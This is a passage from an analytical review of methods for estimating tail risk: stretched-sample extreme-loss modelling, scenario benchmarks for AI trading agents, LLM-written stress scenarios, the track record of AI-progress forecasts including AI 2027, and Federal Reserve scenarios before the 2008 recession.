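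Suppose a loss is the sum of two independent shocks, each with a standard normal distribution, and the loss exceeds 8. The probability density is proportional to $e^{-16}$ when both shocks are 4, and to $e^{-32}$ when one is 8 and the other is 0, so the second case is about nine million times less likely. Nearly every loss above 8 therefore comes from two shocks of roughly equal size. Fatter tails can reverse this. If the chance of a shock larger than $x$ fell as $e^{-\sqrt{x}}$, very large losses would usually come from one enormous shock. The shape of the tail thus determines whether a catastrophe is more likely to come from moderate failures that coincide or from a single extreme one.

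Deo's method takes observed combinations of shocks and stretches them:

$$z_j \;\to\; z_j\, s^{\kappa_j}, \qquad \kappa_j = \frac{\log(1+z_j)}{\max_i \log(1+z_i)}$$

The largest shock grows by the full factor $s$, and smaller ones grow by less. With $s = 2$, shocks of 8 and 2 become 16 and about 2.8. The analyst calculates the loss for every stretched combination and keeps the combinations whose loss exceeds the chosen threshold. Deo proves that, for very large losses, the most likely combinations are the same in the stretched sample as in the original distribution.

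Stretching also makes large losses much more common in the sample. If the original probability of passing the threshold is $p$, the new one is roughly $p^{1/s^{\alpha}}$, where $\alpha$ describes how fast the fattest tail shrinks. With $\alpha = 1.2$ and $s = 2$, a probability of one in 1,000 becomes about 5 percent. A sample of 1,000 then contains about 50 such losses on average instead of one. In the experiments, Deo chooses $s$ to produce roughly 50.

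#### Where the rival generators failed

Deo tests the method on two simulated financial networks, using a million draws from the true model as the reference. One is a reinsurance market in which 30 insurers share the losses on 10 risky objects. The other has 30 banks that owe one another money, so one bank's failure to pay can cause another's. Each generator receives between 250 and 1,000 observations, and Deo repeats the test 1,000 times.

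One of the two rival methods is a Gaussian copula, a standard way of joining separate distributions using correlations, which Deo gives the correct distribution for every individual risk. The other method reuses the extreme losses in the sample.

For losses in the worst 1 percent, the stretched samples match the true model more closely than either competing method does in all three layouts of the banking network. In the reinsurance market, the Gaussian copula produces no samples in the worst 0.1 percent in 100,000 attempts, while the true model would produce about 100. The copula models each risk correctly but underestimates how often the risks become extreme together. The stretched samples still come close to the true distribution of losses and the true share of insurers in distress.

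Deo says that the simple resampler also produces no losses at this level. That seems slightly overstated, because a sample of 1,000 should contain at least one such loss about 63 percent of the time, but one or two losses would be far too few to describe a distribution. The theory covers much rarer events than these tests do. Even with 250 observations, losses beyond the threshold are only four times rarer than an event expected once in the sample.

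#### What has to stay the same

The extrapolation works only if several features of the world persist beyond the data. Each risk's tail must keep its shape. Deo's theorem covers a wide range of shapes, but not the power-law tails that analysts often use for catastrophes. The relative likelihood of different combinations of shocks must also settle into a fixed pattern as the shocks become more severe. If correlations rise in a crisis, the ordinary data must already show signs of it.

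The loss must eventually grow in proportion to the shocks, or to a fixed power of them. A threshold is not a problem if the analyst knows about it, because the formula for losses can include it. In Deo's network, for example, the formula includes the level that banks' losses must pass before they owe anything. But someone has to supply the formula, and it would omit an unknown threshold. A loss that became infinite after a finite shock, as in the growth equation for automated AI research, would violate the condition.

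Deo's method could therefore be useful for AI harms whose causes are already visible on a small scale, such as cyberattacks that spread through shared software. It is much less useful for harms whose causes have not started to operate.

### Nine invented futures

Luo and colleagues built whole futures instead of distributions for FORESIGHT-9, their benchmark for AI trading agents. Three AI agents, acting as policy strategist, macro-finance specialist and chief analyst, each proposed three crises, then reviewed them together in three rounds of debate. The researchers kept all nine and filled in daily prices with pinned noise.

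In one future, the economy grows until the end of 2027, and then a pandemic causes the labour supply to collapse. A deep recession follows, companies start to automate, and AI drives a long boom that lasts until the end of 2033. The recession has no date or anchor of its own, so the simulated prices move straight from the anchor at the end of 2029 towards the next one, at the end of 2033. Another future includes a bank run caused by trading algorithms that behave alike. Neither future involves AI harm on the scale of a loss of control.

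The agents also estimated how plausible each future was over ten years, and gave the automation future 10 to 18 percent. Their ranges for all nine futures add up to between 141 and 200 percent. The total can exceed 100 percent if the futures overlap, but the estimates would not work as a set of weights. Luo and colleagues do not use them as weights, and the futures are not drawn from any probability distribution.

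The researchers then tested four trading agents, each combining one of two agent designs (FactorMiner or AlphaCrafter) with one of two language models. They froze each agent's strategy in July 2026, replayed it on market data from 2020 to 2026 to rank the agents, and compared that ranking with how the agents did in the nine futures.

| Agent | Rank on past data | Median rank in the futures | Futures in which it came first | Return in the automation future |
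|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactorMiner, DeepSeek | 1 | 4 | 1 | −6.7% |
| AlphaCrafter, GPT-5.6 | 2 | 3 | 0 | +48.0% |
| FactorMiner, GPT-5.6 | 3 | 1 | 5 | +109.4% |
| AlphaCrafter, DeepSeek | 4 | 2 | 3 | +15.7% |

The median correlation between the historical ranking and the rankings in the futures was −0.80, where −1 would be a complete reversal. The historical winner stayed first in one of the nine futures.

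These results are less dramatic than they look. With four agents, one random ordering in six gives a correlation of −0.8 or lower. By luck, a historical winner would stay first in about two of the nine futures, so staying first in one is not surprising. The nine futures are not independent tests, because they share the same agents and method of construction. Each agent also ran only once in each future. When Luo and colleagues rank the agents by return relative to volatility instead, the median correlation is only −0.20. The comparison is also between frozen strategies, replayed on data they had learned from, and agents that kept adapting. It supports the claim that success on past data did not identify the best agent for these futures, but not the claim that past success predicts poor performance.

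A simple strategy of holding all 15 assets in equal amounts and rebalancing every ten trading days beat the AI agents in 31 of 36 runs, with an average return of 70 percent. Buying the same assets and leaving them alone beat the agents in only 3 runs, with an average return of 22 percent. Luo and colleagues suspect that the way they built the price paths contributed to this gap. A pinned path that has risen above its line has to come back down by the next anchor, so selling whatever has recently gone up tends to be profitable. Real prices are not constrained in this way. Conditioning therefore introduced a regularity that no expert intended, and a strategy could profit from it without understanding any of the crises.

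### Language models as writers of scenarios

AI agents that can write nine futures could presumably write thousands. *LLM-Generated Counterfactual Stress Scenarios for Portfolio Risk Simulation via Hybrid Prompt-RAG Pipeline* (Soleimani, 2025) tests what AI-written scenarios would contribute. The experiment has no true answer, but Soleimani controls everything the models receive and can therefore work out where a scenario's severity comes from.

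In the August 2026 revision of the study, GPT-5.6-luna and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B write recession scenarios for the seven G7 economies. Each scenario gives figures for economic growth, inflation and the central bank's interest rate in late 2027. Each of the 30 versions of the prompt is used with and without recent news and with and without data on similar countries, which makes 840 scenarios per run. Soleimani compares the figures with the International Monetary Fund's projections and converts the differences into losses on two investment portfolios.

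The main calculation gives a value-at-risk about four times as high as baselines estimated from past market data. Most of the severity came from the standard prompts, which specified how deep the recession should be, so the result is weak evidence that language models can generate worse outcomes than history contains. When Soleimani removed that instruction, GPT-5.6-luna's recessions became 1.6 percentage points milder.

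Even with the same scenarios, the multiple also depends on the assumption that each percentage point of lost growth lowers share prices by 3.5 percent over a quarter. Soleimani tried to estimate this figure from 43 quarters of American data, but the estimated relationship had the wrong sign and was too weak to use.

Before calculating losses, the pipeline removes scenarios that fail a plausibility filter. The filter rejects growth or contraction of more than 10 percent, inflation above 20 percent, and interest rates below −1 or above 15 percent. It also rejects recessions in which growth is less than half a percentage point below the projection, and some inconsistent combinations, such as a deep recession with falling inflation and rising interest rates but no credible explanation. It removed 0.2 percent of GPT-5.6-luna's scenarios and 11.4 percent of Llama's. Soleimani calls the filter a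 guardrail and does not claim that an economist would find the remaining scenarios realistic. In 90 percent of cases, Llama's stated changes did not match its figures.

The limits are reasonable for an ordinary recession, but they would remove many of the outcomes that matter for catastrophic AI risk. The filter would reject an economy that grew by 30 percent a year because of automation, or one that shrank by 15 percent after an attack on its infrastructure. Soleimani recommends using language models to supply the story and the affected industries, while people set the severity. For a tail-risk estimate, generating more scenarios therefore does not add evidence about how bad things could get.

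### From a built world to the real one

A method's failure in a simulated world is strong evidence against it. Deo's Gaussian copula had the correct distribution for every individual risk, which no real analyst would have, and it still missed the extreme losses. Success is evidence only about worlds with a similar structure. Researchers usually choose that structure knowing which method they want to test, and a method should do well in a world that satisfies the assumptions it was derived from.

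Tests on real data avoid this circularity but can check less. Qadi, Schröder and Medda (2026), in *A Three-Factor Hull—White Scenario Generator for Macro-Financial Stress Forecasting*, built a simulator that takes a specified path for interest rates and returns a distribution of outcomes for share prices, economic activity and the riskiness of banks, among other variables. On data from 2017 to 2024, its ranges were well calibrated for the variables that move every week. But at a weekly scale, interest rates at different maturities added no measurable information about these variables beyond their own recent past. Qadi and colleagues conclude that the simulator's value lies in letting a supervisor impose a path and see what might follow, but if that path never happened, there is no real outcome to compare with the simulator's results.

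A test of conditioning for AI risk would need to give a simulator an imperfect expert scenario about a world whose true tail is known, and none of these experiments does this. The doublings example suggests how such a test could work. Suppose the true chance that automated research speeds up progress is 10 percent, so the true chance of harm is 5.8 percent. A modeller who uses only the historical fit gets 0.9 percent. A modeller who relies on an expert who describes the mechanism correctly but gives it a 50 percent chance gets 25.5 percent. If the expert gives the correct 10 percent chance but expects 4 doublings in the second year instead of 5, the modeller gets about 2 percent.

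In this small world, the expert who underestimates the mechanism still improves on a forecast based on history alone, while the overconfident expert is off by about 20 percentage points in the other direction. Researchers could repeat this with thousands of constructed worlds and many kinds of expert error. To learn which errors are realistic, they would need to compare past forecasts of AI progress with what happened.

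## How forecasts of AI progress have fared

Since 2021, forecasters have made enough dated predictions about AI to show which errors are realistic. The median forecast can be too high or too low, or outcomes can fall outside the stated ranges more often than they should. The second kind of error, in the tail, is worse for a stress test because a narrow range in the wrong place excludes the real outcome from the simulation. A wrong median is tolerable if the range around it includes what happens.

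Most of the forecasts below were about test scores, revenue and dates, and none concerned a catastrophe that later occurred. They can therefore be used to check the growth rates and anchors that serve as inputs to a stress test, but not the chance of harm it estimates.

### The first contests

In 2021, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt organised a contest to forecast the best AI scores on four benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. For MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, the central forecast was 12.7 percent by June 2022. Google's Minerva model reached 50.3 percent that month. When Steinhardt reviewed the first year, he found that two of the four results fell outside the forecasters' 90 percent ranges. If the ranges had been accurate and the results independent, the chance of two or more misses would have been about 5 percent. AI fell short of the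 forecast on only one benchmark, which measured how well image-recognition systems resist deliberately altered pictures.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament followed in 2022. Its 169 participants were subject-matter experts and superforecasters, who have excellent records on short-range questions about world events. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, scores the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to resolve. The next table gives the probability each group assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

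| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

A 90 percent range normally leaves 5 percent on each side. If the figures in the table are the chances of a result at least that good, the Olympiad result fell above the superforecasters' range, while all four results fell within the experts' range, although the experts' central forecasts were too low.

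Across all 38 questions, individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but there was no evidence that it beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that the rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Stress tests mostly concern extreme outcomes, and this result is weaker evidence about forecasts of those than about forecasts of typical outcomes.

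The participants overestimated progress in two technologies outside AI. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 (experts) or $4.50 (superforecasters) a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 30 times as much as the machines actually did. A modeller could not have corrected the participants' forecasts by assuming faster progress in every technology.

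### A survey of forecasts for 2025

A newer survey by the AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines that outperform people at every task by 2030, and three quarters gave more than a 10 percent chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, like human extinction. People with these views might write a catastrophic scenario. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their answers with the results. The survey asked for ranges that respondents were 80 percent confident in, and about a third gave them.

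| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (expert baseline = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld, computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
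| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 58% |
| Americans who call computers or technology the top US problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

(Epoch AI later raised the OSWorld outcome from 66.3 percent, and the last column may still reflect the older figure.)

Of all the forecasters' ranges for the five benchmarks, 81 percent contained the outcome, almost exactly the intended share. For revenue and public concern, only 65 percent did. The 906 ranges covered just seven outcomes, so this is a much smaller test than it looks. Still, the forecasters judged their uncertainty about benchmarks roughly correctly but were overconfident about AI's effects on the world.

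On SWE-Bench, the median forecast was seven points too high, but most people's ranges were wide enough to include the result. On revenue, the median was too low and most people's ranges missed the result. Many respondents assumed that revenue would keep doubling or tripling each year, which would have given at most $19.2 billion even from the correct starting point of about $6.4 billion. Revenue grew almost fivefold. Extrapolating the trend might have helped on Cybench, however. Epoch AI attributes the low Cybench forecast partly to people who ignored the benchmark's trend and partly to people who thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores for hacking.

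Forecasters also overreacted to individual results. Before OpenAI announced its o3 model, the median forecast for FrontierMath was around 30 percent below the eventual score. After o3 raised the record from 2 to about 25 percent, the median forecast rose to around 10 percent above the eventual score.

The survey questions that came closest to asking about harm were about OpenAI's own risk ratings. The median respondent gave a 60 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its cybersecurity rating from low to medium, and a 65 percent chance that it would do the same for autonomy. OpenAI raised both. It also raised its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which the median respondent had given only a 30 percent chance. Many respondents had not expected AI to give meaningful help to people with only basic training. A higher rating is a judgement about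 what a model could help someone do, which is still several steps away from an attack.

The most accurate forecasters do not agree about catastrophe, so a modeller cannot simply take scenario weights from them. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted benchmark results about as accurately as everyone else. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-range questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk.

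### Task length and mathematics

METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks that AI can complete, has become a popular basis for forecasts. In December 2025, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete about half of the tasks that take people nearly five hours. RAND's review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes this result as above the trend, so extending the 2019–2025 record would have given too low a forecast.

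Professional forecasters using the same data also had to revise their estimates toward faster progress. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland had cut their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to the 4 and 4.5 months quoted in the worked example. Over two years, cutting the doubling time from 5.5 to 4 months roughly triples the forecast task length.

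Experts disagreed widely about how AI would progress in mathematics. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, industry leaders and superforecasters. In 2025 it asked experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. According to the RAND review, a quarter of the experts gave 81 percent and another quarter gave 30 percent.

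The two answers, 30 percent and 81 percent, lead to very different simulators. If the yearly chance of a solution stays the same from 2026 to 2040 until one appears, an overall chance of 30 percent over those 15 years means about 2.4 percent a year, and 81 percent means about 10.5 percent. A simulator built on the higher figure would contain more than four times as many paths with a solution in the first year. Someone who expected the chance to rise as AI improved would assign lower chances to the early years.

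### Grading AI 2027

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (2025) is the nearest thing to an expert-specified scenario whose predicted dates have started to arrive. Published in April 2025, it follows a fictional leading company, OpenBrain, from mid-2025 until AI surpasses people at all tasks in late 2027, and then splits into a "race" and a "slowdown" ending. The project called 2027 the single most likely year for human-level AI, with somewhat later medians, so it never expected every date to hold. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that adding detail makes a scenario less likely to be true but gives readers a specific hypothesis to examine.

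*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the first year of the AI 2027 scenario with events. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) extended the comparison to August 2026. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to the original timelines, published its own comparison in *AI 2027 Update* (2026).

| What the scenario fixed | Date in the scenario | What happened |
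|---|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-Bench Verified | Mid-2025 | Late: 74.5% at the time, 80.9% by year-end |
| Leading company worth $500bn | June 2025 | Late: OpenAI reached it by October 2025 |
| Leading company earns $18bn a year | End of 2025 | Slightly early: OpenAI reached about $20bn |
| Leading company 3 to 9 months ahead of rivals | Late 2025 | Wrong: the lead was 0 to 2 months |
| AI makes progress on algorithms 50% faster | Early 2026 | Behind schedule |
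| China begins to nationalise its AI research | Mid-2026 | No sign of it by August 2026 |
| US defence department expands its AI contracts | Late 2026 | Early: Anthropic signed a $200m contract in July 2025 |

Lifland and Kokotajlo summarise the numerical predictions by calculating a pace, where 100 percent means the world is moving as fast as the scenario. In February 2026 they put it at about 65 percent, and by August their estimate had risen to between 70 and 90 percent.

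Part of that rise may come from changes in the list of predictions. For the August grading, the authors removed the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the badly missed SWE-Bench score, and those about computing power in late 2025. The measured pace also depends on the method of averaging. In February, averaging within categories first gave a pace of 58 to 66 percent, while averaging all 15 predictions directly gave 75 percent, because seven of them concerned computing power. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer the first method for that reason.

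A more basic problem is that a single pace assumes progress will follow the scenario's course, only at a different speed. At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, its events of 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. But the scenario bases its forecasts for 2025 and 2026 heavily on "extrapolating straight lines", while from 2027 it has AI research by AI accelerating progress beyond those trends. Events so far have therefore mostly tested the trends, and have not yet tested the acceleration that makes the scenario catastrophic.

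AI 2027 says that progress during 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than it describes. A year of events could then take anywhere from about ten weeks to five years. A modeller who turned the scenario into anchors without this range would lose most of what its authors believed about the timing.

#### Graders who disagree

*AI 2027 tracker* (2026), an independent project, follows 53 predictions from the AI 2027 scenario. In April 2026 it classed 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead, 10 as on track and 4 as behind. Evidence was only starting to emerge for another 13, and 9 were not yet testable. The tracker argues that the risks in AI 2027 are arriving before the capabilities that were supposed to produce them. Its main example is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws without special training in hacking.

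The tracker matches this to the scenario's Agent-2 model, due in early 2027, which makes the event about a year early. FutureSearch matches it to a passage about Agent-1 in late 2025, which would make it a few months late. Both readings are reasonable, because the scenario described Agent-1 as "a good hacker" without giving a number. A scenario writer could avoid this ambiguity by stating how many flaws an AI has to find, how severe they must be, and by when.

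Other gradings have similar limits. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight major predictions from *Situational Awareness*, an earlier essay that forecast human-level AI by 2027. It rates three as on track, four as undecided and one as wrong, the prediction that open-source models would fade. The annual State of AI Report (2026) counts 33 of its 69 forecasts since 2018 (48 percent) as full successes. Those forecasts came without probabilities, so nobody can tell whether that is a good result or whether the forecasts were overconfident.

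### Slower effects on work and public opinion

Productivity gains have been harder to find than benchmark gains. In a randomised trial that the RAND review describes, METR found that experienced programmers using AI tools in early 2025 took 19 percent longer than those without them. The programmers believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster. Research on Denmark found that AI had very little effect on the labour market up to early 2024. Both studies covered systems that are now old. A later METR study estimated that AI tools increased coding speed by between 4 and 20 percent. METR thought this was an underestimate because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part.

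AI 2027 overestimated how much AI was helping researchers, even in the period before its scenario began. Its authors have since lowered their estimate for early 2025, and their estimate for the end of that year was about what they had originally assumed for the start. Lifland and colleagues call their forecast of public concern their biggest error, although they suspect the survey question was a poor measure, since AI now seems much more prominent in public debate.

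Revenue ran ahead of forecasts during the same period. A simulator that measured AI's economic effect by revenue would have given a different picture from one that used measured productivity. Experts should specify which measure they mean in a scenario, especially if the harm comes from AI replacing workers or running important systems.

### How the authors changed their model

The AI Futures Project's forecasts centre on the "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. During 2025, AI 2027's authors moved their expected dates for comparable milestones later. In April 2026 they moved them earlier again, with Kokotajlo's median going from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. FutureSearch had been more conservative from the start, and its forecast for a similar milestone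 moved only from 2032 to 2031.

In August the authors added two alternatives to task length. One uses the relation between a company's revenue and the capability of its models. The other, which they prefer, uses the speed-up that AI gives to programmers. If $u_0$ is the present speed-up and $d$ is the time in which the gain above 1 doubles, the speed-up after $t$ months is

$$u(t) = 1 + (u_0 - 1)\,2^{t/d}.$$

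Kokotajlo's median estimates are a present speed-up of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a speed-up of 20 for the automated coder. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. Keeping his other estimates and changing only the present speed-up gives very different dates:

| Present speed-up | Basis | Speed-up reaches 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Kokotajlo's approximate lower bound, from the METR study | Spring 2030 |
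| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | Spring 2028 |
| 4 | Average estimate by Anthropic staff in April 2026 | Autumn 2027 |

A quantity that someone could measure today accounts for two and a half years of uncertainty. Better data on it would improve the scenario more than further debate about 2030.

The three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo takes as a reason for slightly more confidence. That seems only partly justified, because the same three people chose the inputs for each method. They did their best not to look at the results before choosing, but acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views.

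A forecaster's judgement has also corrected a formal model. When AI 2027 came out, its model gave a median date of December 2028 for a superhuman coder. Lifland's own estimate was 2030, to allow for unknown mistakes in the model, and he now thinks his later date was closer. He still adds time for unknown mistakes, though less than before.

### Few independent models

The RAND review, published in April 2026, describes the field as having "few independent models and modelers". A single team or person typically produces each influential model, and outside researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce the results, find coding errors or test other assumptions. Nobody can yet score forecasts of human-level AI, because it has not arrived. The review cites an analysis of 95 older predictions in which experts' dates were indistinguishable from non-experts'.

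Expected dates have moved much earlier. The median in a large survey of AI researchers went from 2060 in 2022 to 2047 in 2023. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median for a less demanding definition went from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Shifts this large and this consistently in one direction should have been rare if forecasters' earlier ranges had been well calibrated.

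Independent checking could catch errors like the one in AI 2027's original graph of task length. By early 2026, progress was 66 percent as fast as the graph's mistaken curve and 104 percent as fast as a central curve from the actual model. Someone who took anchors from the graph would have concluded that the forecast was far too aggressive, when on this measure it was almost exactly right.

Different groups also rely on the same evidence. The AI Futures Project and FutureSearch both built their original forecasts largely on METR's task-length data, and in April 2026 both moved their dates earlier after METR's figures had risen faster than expected. Their forecasts are therefore not fully independent, and a modeller who combines scenarios from the two groups should not narrow the range of dates merely because the groups agree.

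## What financial scenarios showed before real crises

There has not yet been an AI catastrophe against which to check forecasts of AI progress. Banks, mortgage companies and central banks, however, have been through several financial crises, and some of the scenarios they wrote beforehand are now public. Those scenarios are the closest available evidence on whether experts make the bad futures they describe severe enough.

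The best-measured case comes from the US Federal Reserve. Before each meeting of the committee that sets interest rates, staff write a confidential briefing with a baseline forecast and several alternative scenarios, which the Federal Reserve releases about five years later. Adrian and colleagues examined the briefing from December 2007, the month later officially dated as the start of the Great Recession.

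### The scenarios of December 2007

In the baseline, the US economy grew by 1.3 percent in 2008. Growth was positive in six of the seven domestic scenarios. In the worst, a credit crunch, the economy shrank by 0.4 percent. In the next worst, a deeper fall in the housing market, it grew by 0.9 percent. The economy actually shrank by about 2.5 percent between the end of 2007 and the end of 2008, and it kept shrinking into the middle of 2009.

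The staff had noticed that something was wrong, and in that briefing they replaced a milder scenario about housing with a credit crunch. But they gave no probabilities, so a reader could not tell how seriously to take it.

Two other groups did put probabilities on a contraction that month. The Survey of Professional Forecasters, which averages the views of outside economists, implied a 7 percent chance that the economy would shrink. Staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, in a confidential briefing of their own, implied 25 percent. (Their original chart gave roughly 15 percent, but for average output over the whole of 2008. Adrian and colleagues converted both forecasts to growth over the year to the fourth quarter.)

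Adrian and colleagues attribute the difference to the information the New York staff had. Their bank trades in financial markets every day and supervises the largest bank holding companies, so the staff knew about strains in interbank lending that did not yet show up in the economic statistics. Its president, Timothy Geithner, had already warned the committee in August 2007 that larger financial institutions might fail. The New York staff also routinely weighted their scenarios by judgement and combined them into one distribution.

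This is encouraging for expert scenarios, although one recession cannot prove that 25 percent was the right number. It also suggests that the choice of experts matters. For AI, the people with a comparable view work inside the leading companies, which supports GovAI's proposal for resident auditors.

### How much of the risk the scenarios covered

Adrian and colleagues then asked how well any weighted mix of the Washington scenarios could reproduce the New York distribution. They call the method scenario synthesis. It needs a measure of how far two distributions overlap, and theirs is

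$$\pi = \int \frac{f(y)\,p(y)}{f(y)+p(y)}\,dy,$$

where $p$ is the reference distribution and $f$ is the mix of scenarios. Suppose someone tosses a coin to choose one of the two distributions and draws an outcome from it. An observer who knows both curves, but not the result of the toss, works out the probability that the outcome came from each. The measure $\pi$ is the average probability that the observer gives to the wrong one.

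If the curves are identical, the observer can only say 50 percent, so $\pi$ is 0.5. $\pi$ can never be higher than this, because $4fp$ is at most $(f+p)^2$, which makes the expression inside the integral at most $(f+p)/4$. Each curve has a total area of 1, so the integral is at most 0.5.

Scores tend to look better than they are. If a reference gives a recession a 25 percent chance and a set of scenarios gives it 5 percent, then counting only the two outcomes,

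$$\pi = \frac{0.25 \times 0.05}{0.30} + \frac{0.75 \times 0.95}{1.70} \approx 0.46.$$

The baseline alone scored 0.40 against the New York distribution, and the best mix of scenarios scored 0.43. Measured by effective sample size, coverage rose from 58 to 69 percent. Adding all the scenarios to the baseline closed only about a quarter of the gap to full coverage.

The credit crunch received a weight of 24 percent, the same as the baseline and two optimistic scenarios. They tied because of a rule that no scenario may weigh more than the baseline. The housing scenario got less than 1 percent because it was too close to the baseline to help, not because housing was unimportant.

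The overlap score does not say how the mix did in the tail. The curves that Adrian and colleagues fitted make it possible to work this out approximately:

| Distribution | Chance of any contraction | Chance of a contraction of 2.5% or more |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 12% | Under 0.1% |
| Credit crunch scenario | 64% | 3% |
| Best mix of scenarios | 21% | 0.8% |
| New York Fed | 25% | 8% |
| Professional forecasters | 7% | 0.5% |

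The best mix gives a chance of recession close to the New York Fed's, but only a tenth of the New York Fed's chance of a recession as deep as the one that followed. Much of this difference comes from the spread within the credit crunch scenario. The Federal Reserve had published only a central figure for each scenario, so Adrian and colleagues gave every scenario the baseline's spread. If the credit crunch had twice that spread and kept its weight, the mix would give about a 4 percent chance of a recession that deep. The worked example of an AI catastrophe had the same weakness, because the analyst's choice of spread determined the chance of passing 10 doublings.

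The overlap score would be a poor check on scenarios for AI catastrophes. If a set of scenarios matches the reference perfectly except that it omits a disaster with probability $q$, the score is $(1-q)/(2-q)$. With $q$ at 1 percent, this is 0.497, almost the same as the 0.5 for a perfect match. An analyst who cares about rare disasters needs to compare the tails separately.

#### Why the scenarios were too mild

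Adrian and colleagues give two reasons. First, the two pessimistic scenarios were mild compared with the New York distribution, and even milder compared with what followed. Second, the staff produced every scenario with the same model, which lacked the bank runs and forced sales that turn a bad year into a financial crisis.

The December 2007 briefing also had a separate set of international scenarios, which Adrian and colleagues leave out. One of these included a downside risk to the US economy, which they say qualifies their conclusion but does not overturn it. They also point out that scenarios for monetary policy usually cover large risks rather than extreme ones, while bank supervisors deliberately examine extreme risks. The staff were not trying to write the worst plausible case, so the episode is better evidence about ordinary scenario writing than about stress tests.

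#### When the reference is wrong

The same mix-fitting procedure gives the credit crunch a weight of about 1 percent when the professional forecasters' distribution is the reference. The score rises to 0.45, and the remaining gap is mainly on the optimistic side. An official who relied on this check in December 2007 would have concluded that the scenarios were, if anything, too pessimistic.

The most optimistic scenario alone scored 0.47, better than the best permitted mix, because the rule about the baseline stopped the mix from giving that scenario more weight than the baseline. Modellers who use the method for AI should probably report results with and without the rule, particularly if the baseline is the part people distrust.

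### A calmer year and the backstop

The December 2018 briefing fitted much better. Its worst scenario was a recession starting in financial markets, with a contraction of 0.7 percent in 2019. Staff produced it using a model with a more detailed financial sector. The baseline alone scored 0.48 against a New York Fed distribution based on financial conditions, and the best mix scored 0.49, or 96 percent as an effective sample size.

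The baseline accounts for nearly all of the result because it was already close to the reference, so the result does not show that the staff had become much better at writing scenarios. The worst scenario was only slightly worse than the one in 2007, and the year it described passed without a crisis. The pandemic recession came in 2020, after the period these forecasts covered, so it does not count for or against them.

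Even in this calm year, the weights depended heavily on the reference distribution. The financial recession got a weight of 7 percent with the New York Fed's distribution and 0.3 percent with the one from staff in Washington. Coverage also fell when Adrian and colleagues added inflation to growth, and the best mix reached an effective sample size of only 80 percent. A scenario set for AI would have to cover many more than two variables, and nobody has a joint reference distribution for them.

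A 2025 paper by Adrian and colleagues tests the backstop, the artificial scenario with a wide spread that takes up weight when the real scenarios leave a gap. The backstop received a weight of 27 percent for December 2007 and 8 percent for December 2018, a clear difference that a central bank running this check routinely would have seen.

But the backstop could not fill the gap it detected. Even with the backstop included, the 2007 mix left between 28 and 29 percent of the reference uncovered, compared with 9 percent in 2018. The backstop's width came from the existing scenarios, so its 15th percentile was a contraction of 1 percent, the same as in the credit crunch scenario. The 2007 reference was also retrospective, because the New York Fed began publishing that series only in 2023 and calculated the earlier values afterwards. Adrian and colleagues (2026) call it inappropriate to apply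 a method introduced so much later, and use only assessments that existed in 2007.

For AI, then, a low weight on the backstop would not be reassuring by itself. If the reference came from past AI progress, it would give almost no probability to a catastrophe, and the backstop would get little weight as a result.

Central banks have started to use the method anyway. A team at the Bank of England applied it to the bank's three scenarios of April 2026 and found that they captured about 87 percent of the three-year-ahead inflation risk in a survey of businesses. In November, Zimic (2026) of the European Central Bank presented the method to a wider audience in *Looking beyond the baseline*. Its main use may be to show staff which part of a distribution lacks a scenario, so that they can write one and run the check again. They would still need a mechanism that could produce an outcome in that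 part of the distribution.

### A stress test that never changed

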